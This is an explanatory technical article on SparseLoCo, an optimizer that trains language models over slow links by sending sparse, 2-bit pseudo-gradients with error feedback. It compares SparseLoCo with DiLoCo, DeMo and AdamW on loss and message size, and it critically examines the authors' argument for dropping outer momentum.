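# SparseLoCo: an optimizer for training language models over slow internet links

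## The communication problem and the methods SparseLoCo builds on

SparseLoCo is an optimization method for training one large language model on many machines connected only by slow network links, such as ordinary internet connections. Each machine trains alone for a while, then sends the others roughly 1 to 3 percent of its changes to the model, at 2 bits per number. Its authors' main claim is that the finished model has a lower loss (average prediction error on held-out text) than one trained with DiLoCo, an earlier method for slow links in which every machine sends all of its changes.

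### Data-parallel training

A language model contains a long list of numbers called weights. Each training step runs a batch of text through the model and computes a gradient, which has one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the model's error would change if that weight changed. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. Language models are usually trained with the optimizer AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of that weight's update.

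When one machine is too slow, the standard answer is data parallelism. Each of $R$ workers holds a full copy of the model and takes a different share of the batch. Worker $r$ computes its own gradient $g_r$, and the workers then exchange gradients so that all of them end up with the average,

$$g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r .$$

Every worker applies the same AdamW update to the same weights, so the copies stay identical. Up to rounding, the result matches what a single machine would compute from the whole batch. This makes AdamW DDP (distributed data parallel) the natural baseline for any method that reduces communication.

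The gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. With 512 million weights at 16 bits each, a worker has to send about 1 GB at every step. A training run at that size in the SparseLoCo experiments lasts 2,445 steps, so each worker would send about 2.5 terabytes in total. A 400-gigabit datacenter link carries 1 GB in about 0.02 seconds. A home or office line that uploads at 100 megabits per second needs about 82 seconds, which adds up to more than two days of sending over the whole run, with the processors mostly idle while they wait. This becomes impractical for larger models. At 72 billion weights, the size of the largest SparseLoCo run so far, one gradient is 144 GB, and the same line would need more than three hours to send it at each step.

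Slow home internet connections are the extreme case of a wider problem. *DES-LOC* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival family of methods, treats bandwidth as the limit on scaling data-parallel training in general, and the SparseLoCo paper describes the same problem for links between datacenters.

### DiLoCo: synchronizing rarely

One solution is to communicate less often. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *DiLoCo* (2023), building on older work in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data.

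In DiLoCo all workers start a round from the same shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$. Each then takes $H$ ordinary AdamW steps on its own data with no communication at all. These are the inner steps, and $H$ is the communication interval. The copies drift apart, and at the end of the round worker $r$ holds its own weights $\theta_r^{(t)}$. It computes how far it has moved:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_r^{(t)} .$$

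This difference is the pseudo-gradient. The order of subtraction gives it the sign of a gradient, so that subtracting it from the shared weights moves them towards the worker's. The workers exchange pseudo-gradients and average them,

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \Delta_r^{(t)} ,$$

and then take one outer step, which changes the shared weights. The simplest outer step would subtract the average, and the new shared weights would then be the mean of the workers' weights. DiLoCo has something stronger, Nesterov momentum:

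$$m^{(t)} = \beta\, m^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \beta\, m^{(t)}\right).$$

The outer momentum $m$ is a running sum of past averages in which older terms count for less. $\beta$ is the decay and $\eta$ is the outer learning rate. With $\beta = 0.9$, a common value, a pseudo-gradient from ten rounds ago still contributes about a third of its original size. If the workers keep moving a weight in the same direction every round, $m$ builds up to ten times a single round's movement and the shared weight changes faster, but movements that alternate in sign mostly cancel. Every worker receives the same averages, so every worker holds the same $m$.

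Communication falls by a factor of $H$, so the 512-million-weight run with $H = 50$ needs about 49 exchanges instead of 2,445. AdamW's running averages stay on each worker. An alternative called Local Adam synchronizes them along with the weights, which triples the traffic. Iacob and colleagues object that keeping optimizer state local is a heuristic without convergence guarantees and can be unstable at some batch sizes.

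There is a practical price as well. Thérien, Huang and colleagues, in *MuLoCo*, call it DiLoCo's biggest problem that performance drops as the number of workers grows. Their own remedy is to replace AdamW in the inner steps with Muon, a newer optimizer whose updates are more consistent from worker to worker. (Benjamin Thérien is also an author of SparseLoCo, and the two projects attack different weaknesses of the same method.)

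### Top-k, error feedback and quantization

The other way out is to keep the exchanges and shrink what goes into them. Three techniques for this come up throughout the SparseLoCo work, and a toy update with six entries is enough to show all of them:

$$(0.50,\; -0.08,\; 0.30,\; -0.90,\; 0.02,\; 0.10)$$

Top-k sparsification means sending only the $k$ entries of largest magnitude and treating the rest as zero. With $k = 2$, the worker sends 0.50 and −0.90 along with their positions, and the receivers reconstruct $(0.50, 0, 0, -0.90, 0, 0)$. The density, or fraction of entries sent, is two in six here, about 33 percent, while SparseLoCo works at densities of a few percent.

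Dropping entries outright does damage over time. The third entry above, 0.30, is not negligible, but if it ranks third at every exchange, the other workers never receive it. Error feedback fixes this. The worker keeps whatever it did not send in a local buffer, shrinks the buffer slightly, and adds it to the next update before choosing again. Suppose the shrinking factor is 0.9 and the next update is $(0.40, -0.05, 0.25, -0.50, 0.01, -0.10)$. From this update alone, the worker would again send the first and fourth entries. With the buffer added, the third entry becomes $0.25 + 0.27 = 0.52$, which is larger than the first, so the worker sends it instead. The sixth entry's leftover of 0.09 is added to the new −0.10, and the two almost cancel. Small changes that persist are therefore sent eventually, while noise tends to cancel out before it is sent.

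Quantization means storing each number in fewer bits. Two bits can represent four values, such as −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The entry −0.90 stays the same and 0.50 rounds to 0.3, an error of 0.2. The buffer can hold rounding errors as well as dropped entries, so the missing 0.2 need not be lost. Seide and colleagues were already using 1-bit gradients with error feedback in 2014 to train speech-recognition networks.

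### DeMo: sending little at every step

In 2024, Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma introduced DeMo (decoupled momentum optimization), which combines these techniques for language models. Workers still exchange data once per step, as in ordinary data-parallel training, but DeMo changes what they exchange.

Each worker adds its fresh gradient to its own momentum buffer. It then splits the buffer into small blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform to each one. The transform, also used in JPEG image compression, rewrites a block as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. If the block has a regular pattern, a few waves account for most of it. The worker selects the largest wave coefficients by top-k, sends them, and subtracts what it sent from its buffer. All workers combine what they receive, reverse the transform and update their weights. The buffer therefore serves as both the momentum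 term and the store of everything unsent. SparseLoCo later used a buffer in much the same way.

Templar's *CCLoco*, the announcement of SparseLoCo's immediate predecessor, says that DeMo with quantization makes each message up to 500 times smaller than in data-parallel training without quantization. A 500-fold reduction would shrink the 1 GB message in the earlier example to about 2 MB.

### What each method leaves unsolved

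DiLoCo's workers communicate rarely, but each message is still as large as the model because they must combine a complete copy of the parameters at every synchronization. *MuLoCo* starts from the same problem. For 512 million weights it hardly matters, because 49 messages of 1 GB take a little over an hour in total to send over a 100-megabit-per-second line. For 72 billion weights the problem is severe, because each synchronization requires more than three hours of uploading. Rounding to 8 bits halves that time, which is still far too long.

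DeMo's messages are small, but workers exchange them at every step. Each exchange includes waiting time that does not shrink with the message, such as network delay and the wait for the slowest worker. Templar reported that communication often took as long as computation even with compressed messages. Workers could exchange less often by processing more text before each exchange, but without local steps this only makes the batch larger, and beyond some size a larger batch improves the update very little.

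Combining the two methods is an obvious idea because each is strong where the other is weak, and researchers had already tried versions of it. Basu and colleagues combined local steps with sparsification and quantization in 2019, for image networks. Douillard and colleagues compressed DiLoCo's messages for language models in 2025, but without error feedback. According to Templar, nobody had studied in detail how to combine error feedback with local steps for training language models.

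### From CCLoco to SparseLoCo

Communication was a practical concern for Templar because it trains models over Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens, and lets anyone with suitable hardware join. Its first model, with about 1.2 billion weights, used DeMo. The team then announced CCLoco ("Chunk Compressed DiLoCo"), evidently between May and August 2025, since the announcement cites the Templar paper published in May and the first SparseLoCo paper followed in August.

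The team first added top-k and error feedback to DiLoCo without changing anything else, and got poor results. Turning off the outer momentum gave much better ones. They also tried tuning the momentum, but only very low values avoided a loss of quality, and even those did no better than none. Their explanation was that the outer momentum kept reinforcing the compression errors that error feedback was meant to correct, and that under heavy compression the error-feedback buffer could serve the same purpose as the momentum. The claim about the buffer was still a hypothesis at this stage, proposed in a blog post and supported by results at only one model size.

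CCLoco also dropped DeMo's cosine transform. The transform helped when the team applied top-k to a whole weight matrix, but most of the benefit disappeared when they split the matrix into chunks and took the largest entries of each chunk. When they combined the transform with local steps, quality began to decline at $H = 15$, while the version without it performed about as well as DiLoCo up to at least $H = 30$.

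Chunks have a second advantage, in the cost of positions. To point at one weight among 512 million takes 29 bits, which dwarfs a 2-bit value, while a chunk of 64 by 64 has 4,096 positions and needs only 12. (Templar's announcement has 8 bits here, apparently a slip. The team's headline saving of nearly 50 times over 8-bit DiLoCo fits 12-bit positions: at 0.8 percent density, 20 bits per sent entry come to 0.16 bits per weight, a fiftieth of 8.)

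These findings come from training a model with 1 billion weights on 10 billion tokens (word fragments), using eight workers and $H = 15$. At the batch size Templar used, this takes about 160 synchronizations, compared with about 2,400 for DeMo. The team reported a slightly lower loss with CCLoco than with DiLoCo or DeMo, and moved its production training to CCLoco.

SparseLoCo continues the same work under a new name, with a wider set of experiments and a proper explanation of why the momentum can be removed. Thérien lists the authors as Amir Sarfi, Benjamin Thérien, Joel Lidin and Eugene Belilovsky. Their affiliations are Templar, the Université de Montréal, the Mila institute and Concordia University. They posted the paper on 21 August 2025 as *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, revised it on 5 November 2025, and revised it again, under a new title, on 23 July 2026.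 The 2025 abstract says "1–3% sparsity" where it means density, the share of entries that workers send. The 2026 abstract gives the same range as 97 to 99 percent sparsity, which is the normal usage.

The paper was also accepted to OPT, an optimization workshop at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, according to *Bittensor Enters Academic Spotlight with Templar’s NeurIPS Paper* (2025), an article on the Bittensor trade site TAO Daily. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences, but workshops generally review papers more lightly than the main programme does, so the acceptance adds little to the evidence in the paper itself. Thérien's publication list also includes the paper as a submission to ICML 2026, a conference of the same rank as NeurIPS.

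Templar is now part of Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-weight run. Unless marked otherwise, the SparseLoCo figures from here on come from the July 2026 version of the paper.

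## How the algorithm works and why it drops DiLoCo's momentum

SparseLoCo keeps the first half of a DiLoCo round and replaces the second. Each worker takes its $H$ AdamW steps and computes its pseudo-gradient $\Delta_r^{(t)}$ as in DiLoCo. At this point DiLoCo would average the pseudo-gradients and add the result to the outer momentum. A SparseLoCo worker adds its own pseudo-gradient to its error-feedback buffer $e_r$ and sends a small, compressed part of the sum:

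$$a_r^{(t)} = \beta\, e_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}, \qquad \hat\Delta_r^{(t)} = Q\!\left(\text{Top-}k\big(a_r^{(t)}\big)\right), \qquad e_r^{(t)} = a_r^{(t)} - \hat\Delta_r^{(t)} .$$

Here $\beta$ is the decay of the buffer, normally 0.95, and $Q$ is the quantizer. The last formula subtracts the values as sent, after rounding, so the rounding errors stay in the buffer along with the unsent entries. Each worker then collects the messages of all the others and takes a plain outer step:

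$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\eta}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat\Delta_r^{(t)} .$$

SparseLoCo's outer update has no momentum term, and the best outer learning rate $\eta$ with eight workers was 1.0. The buffer is the same size as the momentum that each DiLoCo worker normally stores, so replacing the momentum with the buffer takes no extra memory.

As in CCLoco, the worker picks the $k$ largest entries separately in each 64-by-64 chunk of a weight matrix. For weights that form a list instead of a matrix, *Covenant-72B* (2026), the report on the 72-billion-weight run, describes chunks of 4,096 consecutive entries. With $k = 128$, the density is 3.12 percent.

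The quantizer encodes each selected value in 2 bits by sorting it into one of four bins, and a lookup table gives the value each bin represents. In *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, a 512-million-weight model reaches a loss of 2.70 with 2-bit values, the same as with 32-bit values. At 1 bit, training fails, with a loss of 4.79.

The team also leaves the buffer off for the first 5 percent of rounds, so workers discard what they do not send. This lowered the loss only slightly, from 2.704 to 2.699.

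### A worked example

Suppose a chunk has four entries, $k = 1$, and a worker arrives at the same pseudo-gradient, $(0.4, 0.3, -0.1, 0)$, three rounds in a row. Ignoring quantization:

| Round | Decayed buffer plus pseudo-gradient | Sent | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0) | 0.4 (first entry) | (0, 0.3, −0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.585, −0.195, 0) | 0.585 (second entry) | (0.4, 0, −0.195, 0) |
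| 3 | (0.78, 0.3, −0.285, 0) | 0.78 (first entry) | (0, 0.3, −0.285, 0) |

The worker holds back the second entry in round 1 because the first is larger, then sends it in round 2 as $0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585$. The first entry, held back in round 2, is then sent as 0.78. If the worker kept producing the same pseudo-gradient, it would not send the third entry until round 8, when that entry would have reached −0.67.

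A buffer entry that has accumulated a constant $\Delta$ for $n$ rounds holds $\Delta\,(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1})$. DiLoCo's outer momentum follows the same formula. At 3 percent density, nearly all entries are waiting to be sent in any given round, so most of the buffer resembles a momentum buffer. The argument for dropping DiLoCo's momentum is based on this resemblance.

### What a message costs

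At 3.12 percent density, a model with 512 million weights has about 16 million values to send per round. The values take 2 bits each, or 4 MB in total. Each value's position must also be sent, and this position data takes up more than three times as much space as the values.

The reason is that a value only has to be roughly right, since error feedback makes up for the rounding later, but a position has to be exact. Plain 12-bit positions are wasteful, because a list of them also records their order, and the receiver has no use for the order. All that matters is which set of $k$ positions the worker picked out of $C$. There are $\binom{C}{k}$ such sets, so no code that treats them all as equally likely can average fewer than

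$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$$

bits per chunk. For $C = 4096$ and $k = 128$ this comes to 6.3 bits per value sent. Sarfi and colleagues wrote a compressor that gets to 6.6 bits. It divides the chunk further and uses Rice coding, which spends few bits on small numbers and more on large ones. The message is then

$$16.0 \text{ million} \times (2 + 6.6) \text{ bits} \approx 17.2 \text{ MB}.$$

Using plain 12-bit positions would increase the upload from 17.2 MB to 28 MB. The 100-megabit line from the earlier example, which needed 82 seconds for a full gradient, uploads 17.2 MB in about 1.4 seconds.

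Each position takes more bits to encode as the density falls, because each value could be in more places. At 0.78 percent density, a position takes 8.9 bits, so sending a quarter as many values shrinks the message to about 5.5 MB, a bit less than a third of its original size.

Chunking helps SparseLoCo mainly by reducing the data needed to send the positions of the kept entries. Without chunks the loss was 2.73 instead of 2.72, a gap too small to mean much. Chunks also make it easier to split one copy of the model across several processors. Chunking helped a simplified DeMo much more. Top-k over whole matrices gave a loss of 3.48, and chunking alone lowered it to 2.87. Adding DeMo's cosine transform lowered it slightly further, to 2.83, but raised SparseLoCo's loss to 2.75. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that chunking and the transform both keep a few unusually large entries from dominating.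 AdamW already evens out the size of updates during the inner steps, so SparseLoCo would have less need of either.

### The case for replacing momentum

CCLoco's developers had guessed that the error-feedback buffer could replace outer momentum. The SparseLoCo paper arrives at this idea by starting from DiLoCo and changing one thing at a time.

The first stage has a proof. Let each worker keep its own momentum, $m_r^{(t)} = \beta\, m_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}$, and send $\Delta_r^{(t)} + \beta\, m_r^{(t)}$ in full. Averaging the workers' momenta gives

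$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_r m_r^{(t)} = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_r m_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)} ,$$

which is the rule for DiLoCo's global momentum. Both start at zero, so they are equal in every round, and so are the updates to the weights. This is Proposition 1 of the paper, and it needs nothing beyond linearity. The experiment agrees, with a loss of 2.759 for local momentum and 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo. The 2025 version of the paper presented this match as an empirical finding. Now that there is a proof, the run is really just a check on the code.

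The proof does not extend to SparseLoCo because top-k is not linear. If two workers have updates $(1, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0.8)$ and each sends only its largest entry in magnitude, the messages cancel and the weights do not change, even though both updates have 0.8 in the second entry. The rest of the argument is empirical.

The next stage removes the largest 25 percent of entries from each worker's local momentum after every outer step, much as SparseLoCo removes the entries it sends. The loss was 2.761, no worse than without the pruning. Over the first 20 rounds, the pruned local buffers stayed roughly aligned with the global momentum, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Removing outer momentum from DiLoCo entirely raised the loss to 2.868.

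| Variant (512M weights, $H = 15$, 8 workers) | Sent each round | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | everything | 2.760 |
| DiLoCo without outer momentum | everything | 2.868 |
| Local momentum | everything | 2.759 |
| Local momentum, top 25% removed after each round | everything | 2.761 |
| SparseLoCo | largest 3.12% | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo with random selection | random 3.12% | 2.98 |

If I read the table's "everything" column correctly, the pruning experiment is weaker support than it looks, because the workers still send their whole momentum before they prune it, and the 75 percent of entries that survive keep affecting the weights round after round.

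 In SparseLoCo an unsent entry has no effect on the shared weights at all.

### Why not keep both?

Sarfi and colleagues tested two ways of compressing DiLoCo's messages while keeping its momentum, and both gave a higher loss than ordinary DiLoCo or SparseLoCo. The tests used a model with 178 million weights, and both combinations used 3.12 percent density and error feedback. The loss was 3.30 when the workers compressed their pseudo-gradients and applied global momentum to the average, and 3.15 when each worker formed its local momentum first and compressed the result. Ordinary DiLoCo reached 2.97 and SparseLoCo 2.91. The paper lists no hyperparameter search for the two combinations, so better tuning might narrow the gap. However, CCLoco's developers tuned the momentum in their own version and found no setting that worked better than zero momentum.

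According to the paper, momentum preserves the directions of the largest entries, which then dominate later updates. This could happen in the worked example, where the 0.78 that the worker sends in round 3 already contains a backlog from round 2. With a momentum of 0.9, DiLoCo's outer step would keep applying that value in later rounds until the total applied was about ten times the original value.

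Other work also supports dropping momentum. In Decoupled DiLoCo, workers do not wait for each other, so some updates arrive late. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) reports that the standard outer optimizer diverged on these late updates, and that setting its momentum to zero fixed this at both 10 million and 1 billion weights. This is relevant to SparseLoCo because much of what its workers send is also old.

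The second is a stability theory. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, study a simplified quadratic loss and show that raising the outer momentum can only reduce the amount of noise the training tolerates. For small outer learning rates their condition for stability is roughly

$$\frac{\eta\,\kappa}{(1-\beta)\,R} < 1 ,$$

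where $\beta$ is the outer momentum and $\kappa$ measures the noise in the pseudo-gradients. Going from $\beta = 0.9$ to zero leaves room for ten times as much noise. Top-k and 2-bit rounding certainly add error, but the theory covers uncompressed updates whose noise is independent from round to round, and error feedback carries errors from one round into the next. It makes the clash plausible without proving it.

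### How well the explanation holds up

The buffer accumulates pseudo-gradients as momentum does, but each one acts on the weights at most once, because the worker subtracts from the buffer whatever it sends. The buffer therefore delays and groups updates without amplifying them. In DiLoCo, each pseudo-gradient keeps acting on the weights in later rounds. At $\beta = 0.9$ its total effect builds up to ten times its original size, or six times after multiplying by the best outer learning rate of 0.6.

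Tests of the buffer's decay, $\beta$, are consistent with this explanation. The 512-million-weight model's loss stayed between 2.70 and 2.72 as $\beta$ varied from 0.9 to 0.999. The same change in a true momentum term would raise the amplification from 10 to 1,000. The decay mattered more for the smaller model at 0.78 percent density and $H = 50$, where the loss was 3.21 with $\beta = 0.999$ and 3.08 with $\beta = 0.95$. Entries wait longest in the buffer at low densities, so a buffer that barely decays sends very old information.

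DiLoCo without momentum also applies each pseudo-gradient exactly once, but its loss is 0.17 higher than SparseLoCo's, so amplification cannot explain the gain. Some of the gap may come from tuning. The search for momentum-free DiLoCo covered only two inner and two outer learning rates, and the higher one worked better in both cases, so still higher values might have done better. SparseLoCo's search included inner learning rates up to three times as high.

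When the workers keep the same kind of buffer but pick the entries to send at random, the loss rises to 2.98, worse than DiLoCo with no momentum and no buffer. This suggests that accumulating past updates is not enough to replace momentum, and that the workers also need to send the largest accumulated entries.

The results at different densities are consistent with the momentum explanation but do not rule out others. As the density approaches 100 percent, the buffer empties and SparseLoCo becomes DiLoCo without momentum. The loss rises from 2.70 at 3.12 percent density to 2.77 at 25 percent. But the messages also become less sparse, so the same trend would appear if sparsity itself helped.

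A perfect substitute for momentum would only match DiLoCo's 2.76, so it can't explain why SparseLoCo does better. As a second hypothesis, Sarfi and colleagues suggest that averaging sparse updates emphasizes the important changes and reduces interference between workers. They base this on model merging, in which researchers combine models fine-tuned for different tasks and get better results by keeping only the larger changes from each. The analogy is loose, because different tasks may require conflicting changes, while SparseLoCo's workers train on samples of the same data and differ mostly by chance. The example with $(1, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0.8)$ also shows that top-k can keep a change the workers disagree on and drop one they agree on. Counting how often workers send opposite signs for the same weight would test the hypothesis more directly.

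So the experiments support the practical choice, dropping outer momentum when compressing this heavily, much better than they support either explanation of it.

### PULSELoCo and GASLoC keep the momentum

Two later methods retain outer momentum, and Eugene Belilovsky is an author of both as well as of SparseLoCo.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) introduces PULSELoCo for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from automatically checked answers. PULSELoCo closely resembles the combination that scored 3.30. Workers send 3.6 to 5.2 percent of their pseudo-gradient entries, keep the rest in an error-feedback buffer, and apply Nesterov momentum of 0.9 to the average. Yet on four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, it matched DiLoCo to within the variation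 between repeated runs.

The difference probably lies in how PULSELoCo chooses what to send. The model computes with 16-bit copies of its weights, and a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight usually disappears in the rounding. PULSELoCo sends every entry large enough to change the 16-bit copy, at full 32-bit precision, and holds back the rest. This prevents a large backlog of unsent changes from building up and being amplified by the momentum. Few entries are large enough to send because learning rates in reinforcement learning are tiny. Top-k sends a fixed number of entries, so it may hold back large changes for many rounds. PULSELoCo also synchronizes every 4 to 8 steps and ran with only four workers.

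PULSELoCo shows that error feedback and outer momentum can coexist, so their conflict in SparseLoCo is specific to aggressive top-k in pre-training. PULSELoCo's main experiments don't show whether momentum helps, because they compare the method with DiLoCo and ordinary data-parallel training but not with a momentum-free version.

GASLoC, which Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) present in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, differs more. Its workers never all synchronize at once. After each round, a worker exchanges complete, uncompressed weights with one or two randomly chosen peers, so the copies of the model are never quite identical. In tests with a 134-million-weight model and up to 32 workers, Nesterov momentum gave the lowest loss and a plain outer step the highest.

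In that setting, momentum also brings the copies back together faster. The GASLoC paper proves that on a fixed network, momentum can cut the number of exchanges needed from the order of $\chi$ to $\sqrt{\chi}$, where $\chi$ is larger for poorly connected networks. SparseLoCo doesn't need this because its workers all apply the same update. GASLoC also doesn't use top-k or an error-feedback buffer. Its result agrees with SparseLoCo's finding that momentum helps when workers send everything.

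### The missing convergence proof

The SparseLoCo paper does not prove that the algorithm converges, that is, that it reliably approaches a point where the loss stops improving. Proposition 1 covers only the uncompressed variant with local momentum. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, a 2026 paper that builds on SparseLoCo, says error feedback ensures convergence, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports.

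There are convergence proofs for several of SparseLoCo's ingredients. Basu and colleagues analysed the convergence of their 2019 method, which also uses error feedback and is close to SparseLoCo, except that its inner optimizer, unlike AdamW, is not adaptive. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) has convergence theorems covering outer learning rates and momentum when each worker runs plain gradient descent and nothing is compressed.

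*Dimension-Free Buffer Bounds for Compressed-Momentum Error Feedback* (Moayedikia, 2026) bounds the size of the error-feedback buffer independently of how few entries top-k keeps, whereas the standard bounds get worse as $k$ shrinks. This result does not apply to SparseLoCo either, because the proof requires the optimizer to add the compressed update back in before the next compression. SparseLoCo instead subtracts what it has sent and carries forward only the remainder.

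## Loss and message size compared with DiLoCo, DeMo and ordinary training

Most of the comparisons in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* use the same setup. A model with 512 million weights, built like Meta's LLaMA models, trains on about 10 billion tokens of DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. Eight workers together process 4.2 million tokens per step. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo run at $H = 15$.

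| Method | Density | Loss | Message | Synchronizations | Total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW DDP | 100% | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB |
| DiLoCo (8-bit) | 100% | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 83 GB |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.89 GB |

The last column is the message size times the number of synchronizations, so it counts each message once, however many workers receive it.

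At 3.12 percent density, SparseLoCo reaches a loss within 0.01 of ordinary training's and sends about 900 times less data. Its messages are 30 times smaller than DiLoCo's and its loss is 0.06 lower, so its model gives the correct next token about 6 percent more probability (as a geometric average). DeMo's messages are even smaller, but it sends 15 times as many, so a DeMo worker sends almost nine times as much data in total as a SparseLoCo worker.

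At a density of 0.78 percent, SparseLoCo's messages are 94 times smaller than DiLoCo's, but its loss is higher. At 1.56 percent, its loss is 2.74. So at this interval, SparseLoCo needs a density of around 1 to 1.5 percent to improve on DiLoCo in both loss and message size.

The 30-fold figure also assumes compressed positions. Sarfi and colleagues describe their compressor's overhead as negligible, but *Covenant-72B*, which all four also worked on, reports that an encoding close to the theoretical minimum added significant overhead in practice. With plain 12-bit positions, the messages are 18 times smaller than DiLoCo's.

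For models this small, scores on standard tests are less informative than the loss. In the 2025 version of the paper, SparseLoCo scored 45.5 percent on ARC-Easy (school science questions), 35.1 on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and 66.0 on PIQA (everyday physics). DiLoCo scored 45.0, 34.1 and 65.1, and AdamW DDP scored 43.3, 36.0 and 65.6. Sampling error on these tests is roughly half a point to a point, so the scores hardly distinguish the three methods.

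### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions

The August 2025 version of the paper reported a loss of 2.73 for SparseLoCo at 3.12 percent density and 2.76 for DiLoCo. The revision lowered SparseLoCo's loss and left DiLoCo's unchanged, which doubled SparseLoCo's advantage.

The revision added an early pause in error feedback to SparseLoCo's training, but this accounts for only about 0.005 of the improvement. It also added 0.002 to the search for SparseLoCo's best inner learning rate, in the wide gap between 0.001 and 0.003, and this probably accounts for much of the rest. DiLoCo's search at $H = 15$ gained no new values. That may not matter much, because the search already included values on both sides of DiLoCo's best inner learning rate, 0.0008, but SparseLoCo still got a second round of tuning that DiLoCo did not.

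DeMo's message also grew, from 8.5 to 10 MB. These sizes are consistent with a switch from compressed positions to uncompressed 12-bit ones, which puts DeMo at a slight disadvantage but doesn't change the ranking.

### Longer intervals need denser messages

SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo at 3.12 percent density disappears when workers synchronize less often. At $H = 50$, its loss is 2.83, compared with 2.81 for DiLoCo. Raising the density to 6.25 percent lowers SparseLoCo's loss to 2.79. Longer intervals require even higher density. The table gives losses for the same model with eight workers. The runs at $H = 250$ used twice as much text, so losses in that column are comparable only with each other.

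| Density | $H = 15$ | $H = 100$ | $H = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 100% | 2.76 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 1.56% | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.94 | – |
| 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.79 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| 50% | – | – | 2.73 |

Sarfi and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training in a round, because a worker that takes more steps on more text significantly changes more of its weights.

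A second reason may be that longer intervals leave fewer rounds in which to send each entry. Multiplying the density by the number of rounds gives the average number of times a worker sends each entry over the whole run. At $H = 15$ and 3.12 percent density, this is about five. At $H = 250$ there are only about 20 rounds, so at the same density a worker can send at most 61 percent of its entries even once, and its changes to the rest never reach the other workers. Across all the 512-million-weight settings above, SparseLoCo has a higher loss than DiLoCo whenever this average is below 2.5. At each interval, the lowest density that brings the average above 2.5 is enough to beat DiLoCo.

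If this is right, the problem is partly that the test runs are short. The experiments with 178 million weights also suggest this. They used smaller batches and so took about 6,800 steps, which gives 68 rounds at $H = 100$ instead of 24. With more rounds, 3.12 percent density was enough to beat DiLoCo at $H = 100$, with a loss of 3.05 against 3.12. The break-even point in those runs was closer to one send per entry than to 2.5, so it isn't constant, but long training runs may well tolerate lower densities than the table suggests.

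Denser messages also reduce the saving. If positions are encoded at the theoretical minimum size and each value takes 2 bits, a message at 12.5 percent density takes about 51 MB, a tenth of DiLoCo's. At 25 percent it takes 84 MB, a sixth, and at 50 percent 128 MB, a quarter. SparseLoCo therefore achieves both the 30-fold saving and the lower loss at $H = 15$, but not at intervals of 100 or more, where DiLoCo already communicates very little.

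Frequent small messages seem to make better use of total traffic than infrequent large ones. SparseLoCo at $H = 15$ and 0.78 percent density sends 0.89 GB per worker and reaches a loss of 2.79. At $H = 100$ and 12.5 percent density, it sends about 1.2 GB and reaches a higher loss of 2.85. A long interval makes sense mainly when each synchronization has a large fixed delay.

### More workers and other models

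Sarfi and colleagues also split the same total batch among 16 or 32 workers, so each worker processed less text per step. All methods that use local steps performed worse.

| Model and interval | Workers | AdamW DDP | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, best density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178M, $H = 15$ | 8 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| 178M, $H = 15$ | 32 | 2.91 | 3.10 | 2.99 |
| 512M, $H = 15$ | 8 | 2.69 | 2.76 | 2.70 |
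| 512M, $H = 15$ | 32 | 2.69 | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| 512M, $H = 100$ | 8 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.82 |
| 512M, $H = 100$ | 32 | 2.69 | 3.05 | 3.02 |

SparseLoCo has a lower loss than DiLoCo throughout, but its loss also rises as workers are added. In the 512-million-weight model at $H = 15$, going from 8 to 32 workers raises the loss by 0.07 for SparseLoCo and 0.06 for DiLoCo. The finding that SparseLoCo nearly matches ordinary training applies to eight workers.

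In a 2-billion-weight model, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, DiLoCo 2.37 and AdamW 2.34. SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo nearly disappears at this size, mostly because DiLoCo trails AdamW by only 0.03, compared with 0.07 at 512 million weights. DiLoCo is known to improve relative to ordinary training as models grow. If that continues, the main argument for SparseLoCo at large scale will be that it matches DiLoCo's loss with far smaller messages.

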